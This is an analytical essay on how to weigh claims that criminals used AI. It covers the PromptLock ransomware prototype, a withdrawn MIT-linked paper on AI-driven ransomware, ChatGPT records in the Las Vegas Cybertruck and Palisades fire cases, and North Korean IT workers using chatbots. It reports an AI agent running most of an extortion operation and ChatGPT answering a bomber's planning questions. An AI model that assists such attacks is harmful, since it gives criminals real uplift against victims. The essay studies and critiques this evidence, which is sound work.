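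The researchers who wrote the program then contacted ESET. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) had described it as a "research prototype" for studying a future threat, and did not cover how such a program would reach a victim or how criminals would collect the ransom. Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final tests. They had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program doesn't work outside the lab. So there was no attack, victim or criminal author, and AI had not contributed to any harm.

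In its update of 3 September, ESET accepted that PromptLock was a proof of concept but maintained that "our findings remain valid". That is true if "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware" refers to a kind of program, but many readers would take it to mean a crime. CyberScoop encouraged that reading by writing that ESET said it had discovered PromptLock "in the wild", a phrase security researchers use for malware that criminals have released. Raz thought this description had helped the story spread.

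NYU exaggerated too, by writing that analysts had mistaken the prototype for real malware, although ESET had suspected a proof of concept all along.

The researchers' claim of authorship also needed evidence. They could have compared the hashes of their own files with the seven that ESET had published. A match would show that they had the same program, but anyone who had downloaded it from VirusTotal could have it too. Dated drafts of the code would be better proof. There is little reason to doubt the claim, since the university confirmed the researchers' account and the paper describes a very similar program.

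### Hundreds of samples, few victims

Many AI malware samples do not come from criminals. For Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them on customers' machines. They found 12 of them (3 per cent). Research code was the largest category among the rest. Others came from companies testing their own defences, or were ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

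Unit 42 lists signs that a sample comes from a laboratory, such as a single upload by a research institution, detailed debugging notes, or a ransom address that nobody could collect from. Analysts can check for these signs before announcing a discovery. They are only clues, because a criminal's unfinished program might share some of them.

The 3 per cent figure is rough. The search of customers' machines covered December 2024 to June 2025, so it would have missed any sample that appeared later, as PromptLock did. Palo Alto Networks also has data only on its own customers. On the other hand, some of the 12 had little to do with AI. The researchers included one because criminals had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait.

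Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 treats the production of seven versions in six days as a further sign of AI assistance, but this is weak evidence because a programmer could easily make small changes by hand that fast.

Unlike PromptLock, an attack in June 2026 had a real victim. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) reports the security firm Sysdig's account of an AI agent that carried out most of an extortion operation against an organisation. Sysdig inferred the agent's role partly from its speed, since it corrected one failed step in 31 seconds. A person had chosen the victim and set up the servers. Sysdig did not name the victim, so outsiders cannot easily check its account. The case also does not support a claim about most ransomware attacks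 two years earlier.

### How the paper reached 80 per cent

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent, to groups that used AI. In the executive summary, this became "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the paper's four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school, and two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for managing cyber risk.

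They do not seem to have checked each attack for AI. Their own tables, combined below, reproduce both totals from the number of attacks by each group in 2024:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as using AI? | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
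| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's account of stopping the ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Web page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security firm's report on the group's alleged use of AI |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

The ten groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,811, and those of the eight supposed AI users to exactly 2,272. Once the authors had decided that a group used AI, they apparently counted all its attacks as AI attacks. If each of the eight groups had used AI in one attack out of 20, there would have been about 114 AI attacks, or 4 per cent of the total, but this method would still give 80.83 per cent.

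Counting by group is especially misleading for LockBit because it leases its software to other criminals, some of whom might use a chatbot while others never have. LockBit also accounts for so many attacks that removing its label alone would cut the headline figure from 81 to 52 per cent.

The labels had little support. The four groups with US government advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 supposed AI attacks, or 75 per cent. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that none of the cited advisories mentions AI. The source for Akira was a prediction about the following year. Judging by its title, only the source for FunkSec is about a group's actual use of AI, and FunkSec carried out fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks. The paper also cited a general online list of attackers said to use AI, but did not explain how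 the list was applied.

The total is also doubtful. Siegel and colleagues called 2,811 the total number of recorded attacks, but that figure covers only these ten groups, which the researchers described elsewhere as responsible for almost 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. If that is right, the eight groups carried out about 65 per cent of all attacks, even if every label is accepted. Play and Medusa also appear in a table of the "top 10 AI associated" groups, although the researchers left them out of the AI count.

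A published coding rule that stated what counted as AI use and what evidence was required to show it would have exposed most of these problems. A list of the attacks would have let readers test the rule on cases they knew.

### The objections and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and said this was untrue of many groups he monitored. He also pointed out that some of the groups were operating before the generative AI boom.

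Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, wrote that he had laughed at the title and even harder at the methods. He objected that a group seemed to count as AI-powered if it used AI for anything, and that the authors never explained how they knew a group used AI. They had also listed WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack.

Beaumont and Hutchins could show that the paper lacked evidence, but not that ransomware gangs never used AI, since such use may leave no trace on a victim's computers. The 80 per cent figure still needed evidence of AI use in the attacks it counted.

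MIT took the paper offline by 31 October, according to Gooding. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Michael Siegel, the first author, replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. These points are considerably weaker than the claim in the paper's title, which included "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". The 80 per cent figure also cannot show an increase, because there was no earlier figure to compare it with. MIT does not appear to have published the promised update.

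Safe Security's name was on the paper, but the paper had no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Gooding reports that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme. The authors recommended AI for managing cyber risk, which Safe Security sells, and cited one of the company's blog posts. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan also put Safe Security on a panel that Siegel moderated at a 2025 meeting.

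Disclosing these ties would have given readers a reason to check the figure, but it would not have shown them what was wrong with it.

### Counting attacks one at a time

Suppose researchers drew 300 of the 2,811 attacks at random and had two people review each one under a published rule. If they found evidence of AI use in 12, the estimated rate would be 4 per cent, with a range of about 2 to 7 per cent to allow for sampling error. They should present this as a minimum, because some criminals would have used AI without leaving a trace. They should also separate writing an email with a chatbot from letting an AI agent run the attack.

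The security firm Sophos took a similar approach to 90 AI-related cases in 2026. It excluded 25 in which harmless AI programming tools had triggered an alarm and 27 that mentioned AI only incidentally, leaving 38.

Even in 2026, Unit 42 described AI-enabled incidents as a "very small percentage" of the threat activity it tracked. The true share may be higher, but nobody has published evidence that it was close to 80 per cent in 2024.

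### How far the corrections travelled

The 80 per cent figure became more dramatic as people repeated it:

- MIT Sloan published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.
- Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".
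- TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* turned a lack of evidence about the other attacks into a finding that they did not use AI.
- Mugglehead attributed the report to MIT alone and applied the figure to the whole world's latest attacks.

Techzine reports that MIT Sloan gave its blog post a more neutral title after the criticism. TechRadar covered the withdrawal and noted that several outlets had cited the paper, but did not mention that it was one of them. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a company blog post dated 6 November, still presented the figure as current about a week after MIT removed the paper. The post's web address contains the date 28 October, so Expedient may have written it before the withdrawal and not checked the figure again.

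The PromptLock correction was more effective, partly because ESET put its update at the top of the original announcement, where anyone following an old link would see it. SecurityWeek and other trade publications reported that the program came from NYU. The OECD's incident monitor, in its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), recorded it as a university prototype that had caused no actual harm.

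Two days after ESET's update, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) still presented the program as a new ransomware variant. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock*, an alert from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, had repeated the claim on 28 August with the proof-of-concept caveat. The alert cited CyberScoop, which had relied on ESET, so a reader who saw all three had seen only one original source.

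MIT's correction was less useful because its note did not explain the error. Gooding had to link to an archived copy to show readers what the dispute was about. MIT could have left the paper online, marked it as withdrawn and explained that the figure came from labelling groups instead of examining attacks. Anyone who had repeated the figure would then have known what to correct.

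## The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion: chat records as police evidence

Las Vegas police connected AI to a particular crime, which neither ESET nor the MIT paper had done. They had a known suspect and questions he had typed into ChatGPT. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army master sergeant, drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck to the city's Trump hotel, where he shot himself and the truck exploded. Six days later police said he had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

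### What the police and OpenAI said

Reuters' *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* quotes Sheriff Kevin McMahill as saying there was "clear evidence" that the suspect, Livelsberger, had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion. McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. The police also released slides showing some of the questions put to ChatGPT, which a copy of The Verge's report on techyes describes as "tied to" Livelsberger. He sent the questions the day before he rented the truck, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

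OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The company described the answers as well as the questions, so it had probably looked at its own records. Its statement is good corroboration that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, because OpenAI had a strong reason to deny the link if it could. OpenAI also said its models are designed to refuse harmful instructions, but its account implies that ChatGPT answered at least some of his questions.

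### Whether the answers helped

McMahill and OpenAI could both be right. A chat record can prove that somebody asked a question and show what the model answered. To show that the answer contributed to the harm, an investigator also needs evidence that the person acted on it, did not already know it and could not easily have found it elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that some of the answers were "crucial" to the planning, which is a much stronger claim than that Livelsberger asked the questions.

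OpenAI's point about public information addresses only whether the information was available elsewhere, and even that only partly, because public facts may be scattered across dozens of pages. A chatbot that gathers them could help someone who would otherwise have given up. OpenAI also had an interest in playing down its product's role.

What a suspect did after reading a chatbot's answer is often the best evidence of whether he relied on it. If he bought something the answer named and had never looked for it before, he probably relied on the answer. If he had already found the same information with a search engine, the answer probably changed little. The strongest sign of reliance would be a mistake in the answer that reappeared in what he did, because he would be unlikely to make it independently. Investigators who have a suspect's phone and laptop can check much of this by putting his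 chats, searches and purchases on one timeline.

Livelsberger almost certainly used ChatGPT, but the attack is unlikely to have depended on it. Confidence in the second judgement is low because it rests largely on OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's answers.

Civil courts may have to examine more directly whether a chatbot contributed to a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the judge agrees, the court may never decide whether the chats contributed to the shooting.

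### How investigators obtain chat records

Police can get chats from a suspect's devices or from the AI company. In Las Vegas, the devices included a laptop, a phone and a watch. An unlocked phone may show the chat history in the app, along with screenshots and saved images.

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of chats. A subpoena or court order is enough for account data, such as a name, email address and payment details. The request must identify the account unambiguously and specify a period, so police normally need a suspect first. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2025) discusses "reverse prompt warrants", which start from a prompt and seek the person who typed it. It asks whether OpenAI can search for a phrase when the warrant names no account, and how far back the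 search can go.

Few investigators were asking OpenAI for chats at the time of the Las Vegas explosion. The company's figures for government requests, from its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, show how quickly this changed:

| Period | Account data | Chat content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
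| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests it received but only one of the ten emergency requests. Police make emergency requests to get data without a warrant to prevent death or serious injury.

A party offering a chat record in an American federal court must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. A company employee can certify that the records came from its systems, and an examiner can use a hash to show that a copy matches the data on a phone. Neither step proves who was typing. Account data may identify the person who opened an account, but someone else could have used it with a shared or stolen password. Investigators therefore look for personal details in the chats and for other records showing that the suspect was the one typing.

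### What survives

Chat records may be deleted before police know whose records to request. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. "Temporary" chats don't stay in the user's account, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. An agency seeking a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and can extend this once by another 90.

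Suppose a man deletes his chats on 31 December. If police identify him on 7 January, they have about three weeks to send a preservation request. If they identify him in March, OpenAI has probably deleted its copy, and they have to rely on his devices. Lawsuits can change this timetable. In OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times, a court order required the company to keep deleted chats until 26 September 2025.

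An empty account is weak evidence that a suspect never used a chatbot. Surviving records also come disproportionately from people who didn't expect anyone to read them.

### Chat records in the Palisades fire case

No court tested the Las Vegas evidence, because Livelsberger was dead. Two juries heard chat records in the case of Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver whom prosecutors accused of lighting a small fire above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025. They argued that the fire smouldered underground and flared six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes.

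*Criminal Complaint* (2025), from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), includes an agent's affidavit that quotes three of the suspect's prompts. The agent had to show only probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

| ChatGPT record | What it was meant to support | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024: a request for a painting of a burning forest, with rich people laughing behind a gate | Anger at the rich as a motive | Political imagery |
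| November 2024: a message about having burned a Bible | That he lit the fire maliciously | A personal break with religion |
| 1 January 2025: a question about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire | That he was staging an innocent explanation | Worry that he had started the fire by accident |

Strong evidence links Rinderknecht to the account. He typed the cigarette question in the ChatGPT app on his iPhone while making a screen recording that also captured his 911 calls. His phone company's location data placed the phone on the hill during those calls. The Bible message matched one he had sent to a relative two months earlier, and its author gave his age as 28, which fits Rinderknecht.

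The meaning of the cigarette question is much less certain. A smoker afraid that he had caused a fire might ask the same thing. ATF ruled out a cigarette as the cause because of the weather and the speed at which the fire grew. The question was also awkward for the defence, whose lawyers blamed fireworks, because a man who thought fireworks had started the fire would have had little reason to ask about cigarettes. ATF thought the recording showed that the defendant wanted to preserve evidence of himself trying to help, but an innocent man whose emergency calls kept failing might also want proof that he had made them.

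None of the three prompts asked how to start a fire. Rinderknecht typed the cigarette question about five minutes after a camera first recorded the flames, so the answer could not have contributed to the fire. The full headline of TheWrap's *29-Year-Old Uber Driver Arrested for Starting Palisades Fire* (2025) said he "Used ChatGPT to Plan Arson", but ATF had not alleged that. Its agent used the chats as evidence of what Rinderknecht was thinking, so this was not a case of AI misuse.

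### Two trials

At the first trial, in June 2026, prosecutors put more weight on motive. *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reports that a prosecutor showed jurors a ChatGPT prompt and said Rinderknecht wanted "revenge against society". The prosecution called more than 30 witnesses over six days, according to *A vengeful arsonist or a convenient scapegoat?* (Hannah, 2026). The jury deadlocked, with ten of the 12 jurors favouring acquittal.

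Prosecutors then dropped one of the three charges, as Abel (2026) reports in *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles*. At the retrial in November, they relied less on the theme of revenge and more on location data, camera images and expert testimony. They still used the cigarette question, which they called part of an attempt to create an alibi. According to Ding (2026), in *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, the jury convicted Rinderknecht on both remaining counts on 20 November. The judge is due to sentence him on 17 March 2027, and each count carries between five and 20 years in prison. His lawyer, Steve Haney, said the defence would review its appeal options.

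Jurors had to agree that Rinderknecht was guilty but not on what each prompt meant, so the verdict doesn't show that they accepted the prosecutors' interpretation of the chats. One juror, who had at first favoured acquittal, told reporters that Rinderknecht's own testimony was the strongest evidence against him. He had said he was on the hill but smelled no fire and saw no fireworks, and the juror believed nobody else had been there.

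### What cross-examination and disclosure add

Prosecutors can pick the most damaging lines from a long chat history. *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026) reports that the lead investigator, Michael Montevidoni, said the suspect, Rinderknecht, had asked ChatGPT thousands of questions and treated it "like a diary". Many of the prompts asked for images of burning forests. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Haney, stressed while questioning Montevidoni that his client had never expressed a wish to start a fire and that none of his internet searches were about arson.

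A single alarming prompt in a long chat history is weak evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 of an innocent person's prompts would look sinister after a fire. Someone who had typed 3,000 prompts would then have a 95 per cent chance of having written at least one. The rest of the history matters because a repeated theme is harder to dismiss as chance.

Defence lawyers can make this argument only if they can see the other prompts. In American federal cases, prosecutors must let the defence inspect the records they plan to use and must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant. These duties help most when the useful material belongs to someone else. Users can request their own data from OpenAI, but its policy on government requests is not meant for criminal defendants, and its separate procedure for litigants covers only civil cases.

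Disclosure also reveals gaps in the evidence. ATF used phone data to argue that nobody else had been near the fire, but acknowledged in a footnote to its affidavit that Verizon's data for that night no longer existed. Haney used the missing data to argue that someone else could have been there, and pointed to a neighbour who had seen teenagers running from the direction of the trail. The Justice Department's press release about the arrest, *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*, cited cellphone data without mentioning the gap. It didn't mention ChatGPT either, although the chief prosecutor described the request for the painting at a press briefing, according to a Verge report copied on techyes.

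Trials do not always produce a clear answer. The first jury split ten to two for acquittal, while ten members of the second favoured conviction when deliberations began. The evidence and the charges changed between the trials, but so did the jurors. Still, the defence could challenge the prosecution's account of the chats at both trials before anyone reached a verdict.

The Las Vegas police chose which of Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT to show, and no defence lawyer could demand the rest. A lawyer would probably have asked how investigators tied the account to Livelsberger, what ChatGPT answered, and whether he found the same information elsewhere. This challenge would probably not have disproved that he used ChatGPT, but it might have weakened the claim that it helped him. The police could have addressed these points by publishing a dated timeline of his chats, searches and purchases,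 with the dangerous details removed, and letting an independent examiner check it against the devices.

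## North Korean IT workers: a finding supported by several kinds of source

Only the Las Vegas police and OpenAI could say much about how Livelsberger had used ChatGPT. Many more investigators have studied the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, including governments, prosecutors, security firms and two AI companies. Several of them report that the workers use AI to get the jobs and to do the work. But they cite one another, so the number of reports overstates the strength of the evidence.

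### How the scheme works

In 2017 the UN Security Council gave all countries until the end of 2019 to send home any North Koreans earning income there. North Korea kept sending workers abroad anyway, and its IT workers earn the most. The most detailed public account of them comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which 11 countries formed in October 2024 after a Russian veto ended the UN's sanctions panel on North Korea.

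MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) divides the scheme into three stages. A worker builds a false persona, often with stolen or rented documents, then applies for jobs, and then collects the pay through other people's accounts or in cryptocurrency. Accomplices in the United States and elsewhere run "laptop farms", where they receive the employers' laptops and let the worker control them from abroad. MSMT estimated that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from its IT workers in 2024. The workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent of what they earn.

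The scheme predates chatbots. According to MSMT, developers from one North Korean team freelanced for the same American software company for eight years, until November 2024. They would have started around 2016, about six years before ChatGPT came out.

### What each source adds about AI

MSMT cites the UN panel's last reports, from 2023 and 2024, when describing which state bodies control the hackers and IT workers and how they launder money. For its statements about AI, it cites governments and companies instead.

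American prosecutors have mostly had to prove deception. In January 2025 they announced charges against two North Koreans, a Mexican and two Americans over a scheme to get remote jobs at American companies. An indictment is only an accusation, but a guilty plea is strong evidence because the defendant admits the crime. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in her Arizona home, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to fraud, identity theft and money laundering. None of these crimes requires AI, so the prosecutors, like the Libya panel, could make their case without settling the question about AI. Someone who hosts laptops may also never see what the worker types into a chatbot.

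Security firms found more direct evidence of the workers' methods. In November 2023 Palo Alto Networks identified a campaign it called Wagemole, in which North Koreans used tools such as ChatGPT to create false identities and apply for remote jobs. Files from the campaign, accidentally exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub, included résumés, self-introduction scripts and model answers to interview questions. The files are strong evidence of deception, but a person could have written the model answers without AI. In April and May 2024 Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, detected two suspected IT workers using AI writing tools. A company that MSMT does not name reported that workers take profile pictures from websites that generate faces of nonexistent people.

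MSMT also has a section on AI tools, but it is about hackers. Two hacking groups had obtained ChatGPT accounts, and one had also obtained accounts for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises MSMT for blurring the distinction between hackers and IT workers. Some people do both jobs, but a hacker's ChatGPT account is not evidence that IT workers use AI in job interviews.

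In June 2025 OpenAI described two kinds of user behind accounts it had banned. The core operators automated writing résumés to fit particular job advertisements and looked for people in the United States to receive laptops. The others seemed to be contractors who used ChatGPT to complete job applications, and OpenAI saw signs that some operators were in Africa. Users also asked for answers to coding tests and live interview questions, and for help with tools that keep a computer awake. OpenAI could not determine anyone's nationality or location, and wrote only that the behaviour was "consistent with" activity that others had publicly linked to North Korea.

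Two months later Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) made stronger claims. In the accounts Anthropic had linked to North Korean workers, 61 per cent of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 per cent was general programming, 10 per cent was interview preparation and 3 per cent was work on servers. About 80 per cent of the use was consistent with already having a job. These percentages are shares of the workers' use of Claude, so they do not show how much of their work they did with it.

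Anthropic also concluded that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without AI. It illustrated this with prompts asking how to use Outlook and what the emoticon "^_^" meant. But it labelled these prompts "simulated", so they are not extracts from its logs.

On 31 July 2026 the same 11 governments issued a joint warning through the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). They wrote that the workers use AI to hide their identities, may use language models to produce convincing profiles, and may appear in video calls with manipulated images. The alert describes no specific cases.

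| Source | Main evidence | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Findings on the state bodies behind the workers | Attribution |
| US prosecutors | Charges and guilty pleas over false identities and laptop farms | Event, attribution |
| Palo Alto Networks | Exposed résumés and interview scripts | Event, and AI involvement less directly |
| Mandiant | Two suspected workers using AI writing tools | AI involvement |
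| Unnamed company in MSMT | Workers' use of AI-generated faces | AI involvement |
| OpenAI | Its own records of prompts and answers | AI involvement, and attribution only by resemblance |
| Anthropic | Its own records of prompts and answers | AI involvement, and AI contribution only by inference |
| Governments' 2026 alert | General statements without cases | Little that the earlier reports had not covered |

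### How to test independence

An investigator can test whether sources are independent in four steps:

1. Trace where each source got each claim, using its footnotes, links and acknowledgements.
2. Put the sources in order of date, because an early report cannot have copied a later one.
3. Look for details that one source could not have taken from another, and for shared mistakes, which suggest copying.
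4. Ask whether a single error could have misled all of them.

The investigator has to check whether sources are independent for each claim separately, because two sources may be independent on one claim and not on another. For example, the OpenAI and Anthropic reports are independent evidence of AI involvement because each company read its own users' prompts, which it could not have copied from the other. Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant made their observations before either report came out and without access to the AI companies' logs.

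The AI companies relied on outside sources for attribution. Anthropic found the accounts involved through public reporting and private exchanges of threat intelligence. OpenAI compared its users' behaviour with public descriptions of the scheme and linked to publications by Google, Anthropic and the US Justice Department.

Suppose a security firm had given both companies the same list of 100 email addresses it had linked to North Korea, and 20 of them belonged to ordinary job-seekers. Both companies would find the accounts, see AI-written résumés and ban all 100 users. Their reports would agree, and both would be wrong about the same 20 people, though right that all 100 had used AI.

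The government statements are even more closely connected. In August 2025 Japan, the United States and South Korea issued the *Joint Statement on North Korean Information Technology Workers* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which mentions workers "leveraging AI tools" to disguise themselves. All three countries belong to MSMT, which published its report that October. The 2026 alert cited both documents, and the 11 countries that issued it, as listed in The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026), are exactly MSMT's members. The three documents are therefore successive statements by overlapping groups of governments and should not count as three sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* is not a separate source either, because it summarises Anthropic's report and adds no evidence.

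Sometimes an investigator can't tell whether two sources are independent. MSMT thanked six companies by name, including Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks. The unnamed company that described the AI-generated faces could be one of those six or a different company.

This uncertainty makes a second report less useful than one might expect. In the earlier example, a first report had brought the probability of a claim to 50 per cent. An independent second report would raise it to 80 per cent, and a copy would leave it at 50. If the second report is equally likely to be independent or a copy, the probability rises to 60 per cent, which is below the midpoint of 65. This is because a source that copies will always repeat the claim, while an independent one would report 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. A second report would therefore appear for 90 per cent of true claims and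 60 per cent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

Retelling can also hide where a claim came from. Anthropic's full report said that, "according to public reporting", the workers were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies. In its shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) wrote "We discovered that North Korean operatives had been using Claude" to get and keep such jobs. Anthropic had discovered the use of Claude but had taken the detail about the employers from others. A reader who found that detail in both the summary and an older news story might think Anthropic had confirmed it.

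### What AI added to the scheme

North Korean IT workers almost certainly use AI. Confidence is high because two AI companies and at least one security firm observed it separately, by different means. The evidence covers job applications, interviews and programming on the job, although the evidence about programming comes mainly from Anthropic.

The size of AI's effect is far less certain. Anthropic argued that North Korea could once deploy only as many workers as its elite universities could train, and that AI had removed this limit. If so, AI could have greatly increased the number of workers. But Anthropic based this claim on what the users seemed unable to do, and did not count workers before and after AI tools arrived.

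The 2026 alert, by contrast, describes workers who "often possess high-level skills". MSMT also describes a worker who appeared to be a lead engineer at a Singaporean company that issued digital certificates. Anthropic's view may be skewed because its logs record only what people ask, and developers have less reason to ask about things they already know how to do. A skilled developer may also delegate simple tasks to save time. OpenAI's account suggests another explanation. If the core operators hire contractors for part of the work, some of the people asking elementary questions may not be North Korean.

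The income figures don't show a large gain from AI either. MSMT described the $350 million to $800 million earned in 2024 as a "modest decrease" from the previous year. AI may still have helped, because an American crackdown could have cost the workers more than the new tools earned them. The range is also so wide that income could double from $375 million to $750 million and still fall within it.

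The US Treasury put the 2024 income at nearly $800 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. That is the top of MSMT's range, and since the United States is a member, the two figures may come from the same estimate.

MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives a range of $450 million to $800 million for 2025. This range covers overseas labourers of every kind, including those in Russian drone factories, so it does not by itself show an increase over 2024.

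One set of figures in MSMT's 2025 report could help measure the effect of AI. According to the report, a team in Laos earned over $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024, including probably over $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024. If these figures are close to the actual totals, the team earned about $75,000 a month in the last 16 months and about $30,000 a month before that.

The increase came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI may have made the team more productive. But the team may also have grown, or investigators may have found more of its recent payment accounts. MSMT's account of the earnings does not mention AI. As with Maven in Somalia, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations.

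Other services could also have helped the scheme grow. MSMT reports that brokers in Ukraine sell packages of verified accounts for $120 to $160, and that some rent offices with more than 50 laptops running at once. A worker who can buy a verified identity that cheaply may not need AI to invent one. But the worker still has to pass the interview and do the job, and Anthropic's evidence is most relevant to those steps.

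In September 2026 Anthropic defined "uplift" as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Freelance platforms could provide much of the evidence of uplift for the IT workers. For each year since 2020, they could count how many jobs each known operator held at once, how many applications led to an offer, and how often employers ended contracts for poor work. They could then compare operators whom AI companies had identified as heavy users with operators who seemed to use AI little. The comparison would be imperfect, because more ambitious workers might use AI more and also apply for more jobs.

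### The UN panel and its successor

The UN panel disbanded in April 2024 (MLex, *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report*, 2025) after Russia vetoed its renewal and China abstained (Particle.news, *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*). The MSMT took over the panel's subject but does not have its legal status.

| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A 2009 Security Council resolution | An agreement among 11 governments |
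| Members | Up to eight experts, including Chinese and Russian nationals | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| Method | The UN's voluntary 2006 standards | Members' own information and public sources, with companies' reports in 2025 |
| Right of reply | A chance to answer, and publication of rebuttals, under the same standards | Comments from some companies in 2025, and advance notice to 35 countries in 2026 |

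MSMT has improved its right of reply. Before the 2025 report, some members had given China most of the information about activity there, though that is not the same as asking China to respond to a draft. In 2026 the team notified nearly all the countries it intended to name. It printed replies that offered "new, substantive information" or described action a country had taken, so a simple denial might not have been published.

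Individuals have had less protection. MSMT accused a woman in Argentina of managing payment accounts for two IT workers. The passage about her includes a statement from the payment company Payoneer that it had closed the accounts, but no response from her.

MSMT's sourcing is hard to assess. It declared "high confidence" in its 2025 report as a whole and wrote that it had checked the content against multiple sources, but many footnotes, including the one for the 2024 income estimate, cite only "MSMT Participating State information". A reader can't tell which country supplied the figure or whether another country had separate evidence for it. MSMT could say how many members had reached a finding from their own sources without naming those members.

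According to Particle.news, North Korea's UN mission called MSMT an illegal body with no link to the UN and described its findings as a fabricated story. The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the country's foreign ministry dismissing the 2026 alert as "a stereotyped political accusation". These statements are weak evidence, like the Turkish denials about the Kargu-2.

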